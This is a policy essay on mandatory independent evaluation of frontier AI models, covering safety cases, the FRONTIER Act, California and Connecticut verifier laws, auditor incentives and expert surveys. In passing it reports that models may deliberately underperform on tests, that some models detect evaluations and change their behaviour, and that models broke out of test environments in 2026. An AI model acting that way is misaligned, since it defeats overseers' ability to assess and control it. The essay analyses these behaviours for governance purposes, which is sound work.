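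Suppose a regulator wanted a model to give dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. A model that failed exactly that often would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. Passing such a test would therefore be fairly good evidence that a model met the standard, provided the attempts resembled what real attackers do. The method does not work for an event that testers cannot safely repeat, such as an AI system overthrowing a government. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup power, but labs have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

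A better answer is a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent reviewer then looks for weak steps in the argument. For biological weapons, a lab might argue that its model gives a novice little help beyond what existing tools provide, and use an uplift study as evidence. If the model does give substantial help, the lab would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from getting it, and show how long skilled attackers took to break them. It might add that its staff would spot and cut off anyone who got through. If the reviewer finds that the same trick defeats both the safeguards and the monitoring, the lab cannot count them as two separate protections.

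Those are positive statements that someone can check, which Ball said aviation has and AI lacks. He also told Tegmark that, depending on the specifics, he would be open to working out what guarantees labs should be able to give about their models based on empirical evaluations. So the reply to the objection largely succeeds for the misuse of present models.

Tegmark's estimate of how often control would fail suggests that no lab could currently write a convincing safety case for a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. He would say that this is why nobody should release such a system. But a legal requirement for a safety case would then in effect ban these systems until somebody found a better method, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

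### Models with no single use

A jet engine has one job, so engineers know what to test it for. Ball argued that a general model's uses are not limited in this way, and that its regulator would end up with either an enormous remit or a very narrow one. He said Americans regulate the restaurant that sells a ham sandwich, but not the computers that helped get the ham there.

The usual reply is to test for particular harms instead of particular uses, as the American AI Security Act would. A reviewer can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network without knowing what its customers do. The restaurant comparison also fails here, because a model that is good at hacking can be dangerous whatever business its owner is in.

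So the reply works, but it loses some of the burden of proof's appeal, because Tegmark's point was that nobody would have to list the dangers in advance, and the Act lists them. A drug trial can catch an unexpected side effect because doctors watch a known group of patients taking the drug for a known purpose, but nobody can watch a general model in all its uses before release. A short list of harms is practical to test, but the reviewers will probably miss a danger that is not on it.

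### Whether the government could do the work

Ball also doubted that the government could run such a system well. Gottheimer's answer is to use the NSA. He says outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Using the NSA is a convincing answer for hacking, which it knows well. Biological weapons are not its speciality, so it would need help from other agencies.

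The deadline rule protects labs from a slow or understaffed agency, but if the NSA had too few reviewers, dangerous models could reach the market before anyone had finished reviewing them. The shortage of skilled staff also affects voluntary government testing, so it is a poor reason to prefer a voluntary system. It is a better reason to hesitate before giving an agency a veto, because a weak reviewer can block a useful model or officially approve a dangerous one.

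A law could instead require independent auditors to review a lab's safety case against a public standard before release, and let a regulator block the model if the safety case fell short. Labs would also have to report incidents after release. Unlike the Act, such a law could cover loss of control as well as misuse, and outside experts could read and criticise the standard. The law could start with the dozen or so companies that spend the most on AI and expand if a smaller one built something dangerous.

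This design needs fewer government testers, but it relies on auditors, who are also scarce and mostly depend on contracts with the labs they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues do not think the two most demanding levels of audit are feasible yet, so a law that required them now would stop releases altogether. A law that required labs to test, report and admit auditors at the levels auditors can already manage would be much easier to staff.

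## The case for a legal duty whose content experts fill in

A law can require labs to undergo evaluations without specifying the tests. Legislators decide which labs it covers and which harms matter, and specialist bodies choose the tests and replace them as models change. Supporters share Ball's worry that a statute would lock in bad tests, but they would leave the tests out of the statute rather than delay it.

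### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea of "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2023 paper. Governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the think tank Institute for Law & AI. The reasoning is that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the labs do, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Private regulators would be closer to the technology and would have to compete with each other.

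Ball proposed a version called "private governance" in 2025. A lab could join a government-certified private body and get a liability shield in return. If the body lost its certification because of one member's safety failure, every member would lose the shield, so labs would have a reason to avoid bodies with lax standards. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned this into model legislation. Fathom says it gets its money from philanthropists and takes none from frontier labs.

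The two proposals differ on whether a lab can opt out. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a lab would need an auditor's approval to deploy a model under regulatory markets. Under private governance, it could decline to take part and risk being sued. Ball's proposal therefore fits his preference for voluntary adoption but adds a legal reward for taking part.

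Thomas, a Harvard law student, makes a good objection to regulatory markets. These markets are supposed to spare the government from testing models, but an agency has to develop and run its own tests to know whether an auditor's results are valid. He probably overstates the problem, because an agency could repeat a sample of the tests, or compare what two auditors found in the same model, with far fewer staff than it would need to test everything.

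### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its strictest requirement applies to frontier developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier has access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports to the lab and the government at least every six months.

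Smaller labs, those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must also judge whether the framework is good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" in very broad terms. A lab's precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The verifier chooses the benchmarks and methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball joined before moving to OpenAI, likes the bill partly because it avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law".

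Letting experts fill in the duty's content makes the tests easy to update. But weighing benefits against risks isn't a purely technical task. A team that can measure how much a model helps someone make a virus has no special knowledge of how much the model will help cancer research. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

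To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed tests, explain how it will keep them current and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would judge the application, with advice from expert panels. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. The licence would also be revoked if models the verifier had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

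Another clause weakens verifiers' incentive to be careful. After a catastrophe, victims could not sue a licensed verifier for negligence. They would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would risk bankruptcy to assess a lab. But this clause leaves losing its licence as the main penalty a verifier faces for sloppy work.

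A lab that gets a bad report has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the government sees this opinion. But the text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not expressly require the lab to follow the recommendations, though later regulations might. The commerce secretary can suspend a model only if it presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. So a lab could respond to a bad report with a weak plan and still release the model, unless a disaster looked imminent.

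Unlike the American AI Security Act, the bill covers the dangers from models that escape their developer's control and from models that a lab uses only internally. It would also make labs report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. That deadline would not have shortened the period of about a week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

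The duty's start date is also a weakness. A lab must hire a verifier within a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If the government licenses nobody, the duty never begins. That is reasonable when no applicant is competent, but it also lets an administration that dislikes the law quietly block it. Even under a willing administration, labs would have about 18 months from enactment to comply if the government took its full 180 days to write the rules and then licensed a verifier immediately.

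The under secretary could also raise the spending thresholds but not lower them, so a lab that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model might never need a verifier.

The bill went to two House committees in July. Like the American AI Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

### Verifiers that nobody has to use

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create verifiers and auditors but do not require labs to use them. Under the law on verifiers, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 what qualifies an organisation as a verifier. It must first consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law explicitly does not require any company to hire a verifier. If someone sues a lab over harm, a court may consider that the lab was audited to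 a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not settle the case.

Earlier drafts of the bill offered labs more than the final law does. According to LawAI, a developer that met an accredited body's standards would have earned a shield from lawsuits over harm (tort liability). An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. LawAI wrote that the bill had failed, but a version without either provision became law.

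The companion law creates a registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors, who must meet standards of independence, may offer or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions such a ban only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job with the company once the audit ends.

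SB 813 does not require any lab to have an assessment, so its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, was generous in saying that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI’s safety risks" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum gave a better description, telling MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. If a later legislature wants to require audits, there will at least be auditors and a way of screening them.

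Connecticut had already authorized a multiyear pilot in the spring. As LawAI describes it, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Anthropic's proposal is closer to the FRONTIER Act. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report on a draft the company had shown to members of Congress. Labs would have to test their frontier models, disclose the results and get independent evaluations from bodies registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the draft lists would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

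| Design | Who must take part | Who picks and pays the verifier | What a pass earns | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Labs with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The lab picks a licensed verifier; the bill does not say who pays | It satisfies the duty; the lab gets no shield from lawsuits | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
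| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | No lab; auditors must register from 2029 to do covered audits | The lab can hire an IVO at market rates | Evidence that a court can consider | Nobody under these laws |
| Connecticut's pilot (enacted) | Companies that want certification, on LawAI's account | Typically the company, according to LawAI | Some help in court | LawAI mentions no such power |
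| Anthropic's draft (not introduced as of October) | Developers of frontier models | The lab may pay; CNA does not report who picks | It satisfies the duty; CNA mentions no shield | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Only the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would make labs undergo an evaluation, and neither is law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One likely reason is that Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and a court could generally review the order only after it became final. Requiring a judge's order first would protect labs better from a mistaken or vindictive official, but it would probably be slower in an emergency.

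### Hiring your own referee

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection is that labs would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A certifier that wants to keep its client would then have a reason to be lenient.

Most of the designs ban payment that depends on the result. California's law does this for IVOs, the FRONTIER Act for the yearly audits, and Anthropic's draft for evaluators. The ban would stop a lab from offering a bonus for a pass, but the lab could still hire someone else the next year.

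Suppose a verifier has one client. Each year, it has a 30% chance of losing that client to a more lenient rival if it is strict, and a 5% chance if it is lenient. Leniency then makes commercial sense unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by more than 25 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the real incentives could easily be similar. Only a handful of labs are big enough to need a verifier, so losing one would hurt a verifier's business, while a catastrophe that exposed a bad assessment might not happen for decades.

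The FRONTIER Act has some better protections. Verifiers must disclose where their money comes from, and the under secretary can order a further assessment to check earlier findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. Random checks of past work would probably help most, because a lenient verifier could lose its licence before anyone was hurt.

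The government could also assign verifiers to labs and pay the verifiers from a fee on the industry. A lab could not then reward a lenient verifier by renewing its contract. But the verifiers would depend on the government for work, and an official who wanted a particular lab to pass or fail could choose a verifier likely to reach that result. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the California laws take this approach.

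LawAI would instead make labs buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect a lab properly. This works well for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. Thomas points out that even in the nuclear industry, private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, and the government provides more cover above that. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic damage as starting at $1 billion. An insurer whose losses stop at $500 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $1 billion one.

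### A club that labs have to join

Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation, in which companies write binding rules for their industry and a public agency supervises them. His model is FINRA, which every American brokerage firm must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and industry fees fund it.

For AI, Thomas would start with the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that included every major lab except xAI when he wrote in April 2026. Congress would make membership compulsory for labs above certain levels of computing power, revenue and spending, and create an agency to supervise the forum. Each lab would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and the agency would have the final say on rules and punishments.

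In his example, a new model scores above a set threshold on a test for biological risk, so the forum's rules require further tests before deployment. If the results are poor, the lab must add safeguards or hold the model back. If the lab releases the model without finishing the process, the forum can suspend the model and fine the lab, and the agency can go to court if the forum does nothing.

Because there is only one forum, a lab cannot shop around for a more lenient one. Tests could also be updated quickly. A small change could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse it afterwards. A larger change would go through public comment and agency approval over some months. Labs would prefer to call a change small if it made a test easier, so the agency would have to monitor which changes used the fast route.

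The obvious problem is that the labs would write their own rules. Thomas replies that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. That is true, but seats on the regulator's board would give them more power than lobbying does. The regulator would have perhaps a dozen members, so a few large labs could agree on a test that all of them already pass. I would trust the arrangement only if independent directors held a majority and the supervising agency had enough expertise to reject a weak test. An agency with that much expertise could supervise licensed verifiers too.

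### Why labs would support a mandate

OpenAI backed only parts of the FRONTIER Act, but CBS News reports that it had never before supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. This was a big change for a company that favoured voluntary commitments in 2023. Anthropic recommended mandatory testing that year, so its October draft is less surprising.

The charitable explanation is that labs want a common minimum standard. A lab that spends more time on testing will release later and may lose customers to one that spends less. Thomas argues that if the law requires every lab to test, none loses out by being careful. This explanation is a reason not to wait for voluntary adoption, because a lab needs a common standard only if it expects some of its rivals not to test voluntarily.

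A cynic would say that labs support a mandate because it would cost their rivals more. A lab that already has safety staff, written procedures and outside evaluators can comply cheaply, while a newcomer has to build all of this. Thomas thinks this is a small worry for frontier AI, since models already cost billions of dollars to train. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds support his view, because no start-up would need a verifier until it had taken in over $5 billion. But a mandate could still hurt an equally large competitor that had spent less on safety. A careful lab could therefore have a selfish reason to support a good law, so its motive alone is little evidence of whether the law is good.

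Labs also have a less discussed reason to want these particular bills. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier-safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Both texts would limit who in the federal government could halt a model. Anthropic had already seen what could happen without such a limit when the export control of June 2026 kept its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks.

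The FRONTIER Act's limit applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as foreign access to the technology.

### A duty that starts only if labs hold back

Legislators could also pass a mandate now that takes effect only if too few labs adopt evaluations voluntarily within a set period. This would suit people who believe Ball's prediction but aren't confident enough to rely on it. The duty would never start if he is right, and if he is wrong, Congress would not have to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis.

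A conditional duty would also strengthen Ball and Frazier's argument that labs should act voluntarily to avoid a mandate, because the mandate would already be written into law.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Arbel (2026) makes a related case for offering rewards first. He wants tax credits for safety research, advantages in government contracts for labs with good safety records, and tax breaks for customers who buy certified systems. He accepts that rewards alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, but expects them to improve the tests and institutions that a later mandate would need. His proposal wouldn't trigger that mandate automatically, so a legislature would still have to act if some labs ignored the rewards.

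The hard part is defining when voluntary uptake has fallen short. If five out of six labs adopt a test, uptake is 83%, but the sixth lab may be the one that most needs it. The trigger would therefore have to depend on whether every lab above a set size has adopted the test, not on average uptake. It would also have to account for what labs do after a bad result. Otherwise a lab could take the test for three years, drop it the first time it failed, and still count as a participant until the next review.

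Someone would also have to decide whether the condition had been met. The Commerce Department is the natural choice, but a president who opposed regulation could tell it to find that uptake was adequate. The Government Accountability Office is more independent and could publish the facts. It probably could not put the duty into effect itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give the head of that office executive powers. A panel of outside experts could advise, but the labs employ or fund many of the relevant specialists.

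The safest trigger would leave little to anyone's judgement. For example, the law could set a date on which the duty begins for all large labs unless each has published an independent evaluation of every model it released in the previous year. Missing reports would be easy to spot, and the duty would start even if officials did nothing. But someone would still have to check that the evaluations were good enough, or labs could prevent the duty from starting by publishing easy ones.

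## Whether experts can agree on a test

Before labs could adopt a test in the way Ball predicted, experts would have to agree that labs should test, and also on which test they should use and what result should stop a release. By 2023 nearly all experts agreed that labs should test. They have not agreed on a particular test, and when researchers ask how much risk is acceptable, the answers vary widely.

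### Agreement that labs should test

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 specialists whether they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. Fewer than 5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement.

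Those numbers are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording had raised agreement, and they were probably right, because respondents could agree that labs should test for dangerous capabilities while having different tests in mind.

They also described how a practice usually becomes law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt them. This is almost exactly Ball's order, except that they thought the steps often happen at the same time.

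A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, sent 303 experts a survey about 27 safety measures, and 76 replied. Depending on the type of harm, 62% to 87% thought pre-deployment audits by outsiders would reduce risk, and 70% to 86% thought pre-deployment risk assessments would. But the researchers told them to assume that each measure was legally required, well run and overseen by a competent regulator. Their answers are therefore not evidence that voluntary testing would work or that a real regulator would be competent.

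The newest survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), found much the same support among 111 people, mostly American national-security practitioners, questioned between April and July 2026. Respondents rated testing and evaluation the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The share giving it four or five out of five is 74% in one part of the report and 79% in another. Of the 42 who answered the optional cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard, but that group is small and self-selected.

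Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts thought that the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, were most responsible for dealing with its risks. This agreement about who should act doesn't settle which test they should run.

### What a credible test needs

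A credible test measures the danger people are worried about, gives similar results when repeated, is hard to game, and has a justifiable threshold.

Repeatable results are hard to get. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A lab that gives it one attempt has a 90% chance of seeing it fail, while a lab that gives it 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. Both labs could honestly report opposite results for the same model, so experts who endorse a test also have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how long the testers may spend.

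To make a test hard to game, testers usually have to keep the questions secret, since a lab could otherwise train its model on them, perhaps by accident. But secrecy makes it harder for other experts to check the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, and let a few outsiders with no stake in the result see the rest.

The most demanding condition is that the test measures the real danger. Testers can't ask a model to attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy, a safer task that requires similar skills. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the assumptions that must hold before a good result on such tasks is evidence that a model is safe. They were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and thought labs could not justify many of these assumptions at the time.

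They listed three requirements for models that already exist. One is that the testers must have thought of every serious way the model could cause harm. If the worry is misuse, the testers only need to think of everything a malicious person would, which may be possible, though it is difficult when that person works for a hostile government. If the worry is a model acting on its own, the model might find a method that no human would consider.

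The proxy must also be a task that any dangerous model could do. Otherwise, a model could fail the test and still cause the harm by another route. For example, a model that can't write a certain kind of attack code might still get into the same system by deceiving an employee. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers with enough expertise might be able to justify assuming this for misuse, but they did not see how anyone could justify it for autonomous systems.

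Finally, the testers must bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. When testing for misuse, they can use a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, which gives them an advantage over attackers who have only the public's monitored access. If the testers still can't get the model to do the task, ordinary users probably can't either. This doesn't help much with a model that might act on its own, because the testers need to know the true limit of its abilities, and it might deliberately do badly on the tests.

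Labs also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for an early warning skill, or "precursor capability", that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart thought this needed seven further assumptions:

1. Testers have foreseen how future models could cause harm. This might eventually be possible for misuse, but not for autonomous systems.
2. The test tasks measure the early warning skill well, which raises the same problems as any other proxy.
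3. A model can't gain the dangerous skill without first gaining the early one. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated software, but nobody can rigorously show that such an order holds in general.
4. Testers bring out the early skill fully. This is as difficult as it is for current models.
5. There is enough of a gap between the early skill and the dangerous one for a test to catch the warning. Nobody can predict how big the gap will be, or whether there will be one.
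6. Someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including computing power, data and training methods. This may be feasible, especially if labs have to report honestly.
7. Forecasts based on all this are accurate. Forecasters had no track record, and there may not be enough generations of models to build one before a dangerous model arrives.

This is a very high standard. Regulators approve new drugs without having thought of every way they could harm a patient. A test can be useful even when some of these assumptions are only probably true, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

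Experts have a decent chance of agreeing on tests for misuse, which would check whether an existing model would help a hacker or a terrorist. They are much less likely to agree on a test for whether a future model would escape human control, the danger Ball and Tegmark were mainly debating. Labs may therefore adopt good tests for misuse, as Ball predicted, while the danger that most worries Tegmark still has no accepted test.

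The assumption about tracking capabilities also reverses part of Ball's order. If good forecasts depend on labs honestly reporting how they train their models, experts might not be able to agree until a law requires those reports.

### Tests that go out of date

The closest thing the field has to a joint statement is Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, they found that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" and that tests before release increasingly failed to show how models behaved afterwards. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* adds that some countries are making progress on testing and evaluation standards but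 share no consistent baseline.

The *International AI safety report 2026* is good evidence that experts agree that present tests are weak, but that is different from agreeing on a better one. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the report makes no specific recommendations, so neither side can claim that it supports their policy.

Tests become outdated partly because models reach the top of the scale. Many tests of hacking compare a model with human specialists. An AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. By mid-2026, 82% of respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' cybersecurity questions thought AI agents could match human experts on specific tasks. Once several models get full marks, a test can't show which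 is the most dangerous, or whether a new model is much more dangerous than the last.

The test can still show when a model hacks as well as a specialist, even though it can't measure skill beyond that. This would be enough if experts had agreed that no lab should release such a model. But every leading model might reach that level, and the debate would then shift to whether each lab's safeguards were good enough, which requires another test.

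AAP also reports that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behavior, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with what the model does after release, but that comparison comes late if the danger is severe.

Experts may also disagree about what a test has shown. After models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what the instructions in those tests had said. A model that attacks a real company because of badly written instructions is a different problem from one that attacks despite clear instructions not to. They noted that the labs' and testers' public reports varied in detail and rigour, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell these cases apart.

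For these reasons, agreeing on a particular test takes a long time relative to how long the test stays useful. Saeri and colleagues questioned their experts in late 2025 and published in June 2026. That pace is normal for careful research but too slow if standards go out of date within months, as Ball feared. Experts would do better to agree on who maintains the test and how that body must justify each change, although they would then be endorsing versions of the test they had never seen.

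### What result should stop a release

Suppose experts agree on a test and on how often it is wrong. Imagine 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test is informative. A model picked at random has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that chance rises to about 30% if the test flags the model and falls to about 1.2% if the model passes. But about 70% of the flagged models are safe, and ten dangerous models pass.

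Experts who accept every number in the table can still disagree about what to do. Stopping all the flagged models prevents 40 dangerous releases and holds back 95 safe models. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than about 2.4 times as bad as holding back a safe model. An expert who thinks the ratio is lower should ignore the test and release every model.

At the other extreme, stopping the models that passed would prevent the last ten dangerous releases but would also hold back 855 safe models. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is more than 85.5 times as bad as holding back a safe one should want to stop the models that passed too. If "dangerous" means that a model could kill millions of people, many would put the ratio far above 85.5, and for them this test is too weak to justify releasing any model.

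The disagreement gets worse if experts differ on how common dangerous models are. If only five models in 1,000 are dangerous, the same test flags about 104 models, of which four are dangerous, so a lab has good reason to think a warning is a false alarm. If 500 are dangerous, 89% of the flagged models are dangerous, and so are 18% of the ones that pass. People who disagree as much as Ball and Tegmark could interpret the same result in opposite ways without either making an arithmetic mistake.

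A second test would help a little. Stopping only models that fail two independent tests of the same quality would reduce the number of safe models held back from 95 to about ten, but increase the number of dangerous models released from ten to 18. Real tests are also unlikely to be independent, since testers tend to have the same ideas about what to look for.

The error rates in the example are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find. To learn that a test catches 80% of dangerous models, researchers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous. They can give a model a hidden skill and see whether the test finds it, but a skill that arises by itself may be harder to find.

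Surveys suggest that people disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents put the limit below 1%, while 26% put it at 5% or higher, including 12% who put it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. The question covered the total risk to society rather than the risk from one model, but people who disagree this much about the total are unlikely to agree on a threshold for a single release.

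Support for having some threshold is much broader. Between 51% and 78% of the experts that Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought risk would fall if a third party set red lines that forced a lab to stop at once. But people can support a red line without agreeing where it goes, which was also the problem in 2023. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for pausing development if a lab detects dangerous capabilities, but said it was still unclear exactly what the lab should do next.

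Part of this disagreement is about values, so better science won't resolve that part. But experts will probably agree more easily on extreme results. If a model with its safeguards on reliably guides novices through an entire attack, even people with different views about risk would want to stop its release. A rule against releasing such models would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the harder cases.

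### The case against relying on evaluations

Some campaigners who want to prevent the development of superintelligence think evaluations do more harm than good. Under a voluntary system, they say, a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act. A law that relied on evaluations could fix that, but would still leave the burden of proof with the testers. The campaigners also fear that every report of a model passing its tests reassures politicians, and that evaluators keep quiet about their worries because they depend on the labs for access.

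If the tests are bad, requiring them by law could make the false reassurance they give worse, because people would reasonably trust an official pass more than a lab's praise for its own model. The weaknesses of current tests are therefore an argument against some mandates as well as against trusting the labs.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this case. They want labs to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and they want the law to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think many of the assumptions can't be justified yet, so their rule could stop a lot of work. But they would still run the tests, because the results are useful even when they can't prove that a model is safe.

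A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has shown that it can do something dangerous, but if it fails, the testers may just not have tried hard enough. Finding a dangerous ability is therefore usually stronger evidence than failing to find one, although a lab can still object that the copy was easier to attack than the real thing. The British institute's refusal to label systems "safe" matters for the same reason. A report of what the testers tried, for how long and with what access is much less likely to mislead than a pass.

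The campaigners' claim that testing makes politicians complacent is plausible but hard to check, and the events of 2026 partly contradict it, because testing gave politicians cause for alarm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that after the breaches that summer, which happened during evaluations, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

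Even the ban that campaigners prefer would need evaluators unless it stopped all AI development, because someone would have to work out which systems were dangerous enough to ban.

The complaint about independence is harder to answer. Labs control access to their models, which would weaken mandatory evaluations as well as voluntary ones unless the evaluator had a right to see the model.

### Who counts as an expert

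Any panel of experts would need people from the labs, despite their conflict of interest. In the 2023 survey, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at labs.

Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the lab respondents' answers. Their agreement averaged 1.54 on Schuett and colleagues' scale from -2 to 2, higher than that of academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). They were also keener than the others on labs scrutinising each other. But they were less keen on two proposals that could burden a lab more. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development after finding a dangerous capability, against 1.9 for everyone else, and 0.5 on telling a government before deploying a powerful model, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. With such small groups, neither of these two differences was statistically significant, so they are only a hint. Still, we would expect this pattern if lab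 staff sincerely support testing but are more reluctant to let the results constrain their employers.

Besides lab influence, the choice of respondents is another possible source of bias. Only 7.9% of the 2024 respondents came from industry. Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, which also supported the 2026 survey of national-security practitioners. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a sceptic could fairly say that people who worry about AI helped choose whom to ask. Schuett and colleagues admitted that their list probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power. These people would know more about how tests fail in practice, though less about AI.

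Governments are poorly placed to correct for any of this. Several of the national-security practitioners said that officials depend on industry expertise and can't check companies' claims independently. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that regulatory capture by labs was one of the main concerns in a separate survey of 350 foreign-policy experts. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reported that 30% of American adults trusted the government more to decide whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

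A better survey would show a real test and its results to a mixed panel, with everyone's financial interests declared, and ask each member whether they would release the model. It could be run as a Delphi study, the method Saeri and colleagues used, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. People who disagreed only because they had misunderstood the test would tend to converge. If the rest still disagreed after several rounds, the panel should publish the split and the reasons for it, and leave the threshold to someone with the authority to set it.

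## Whether customers, insurers and courts reward testing

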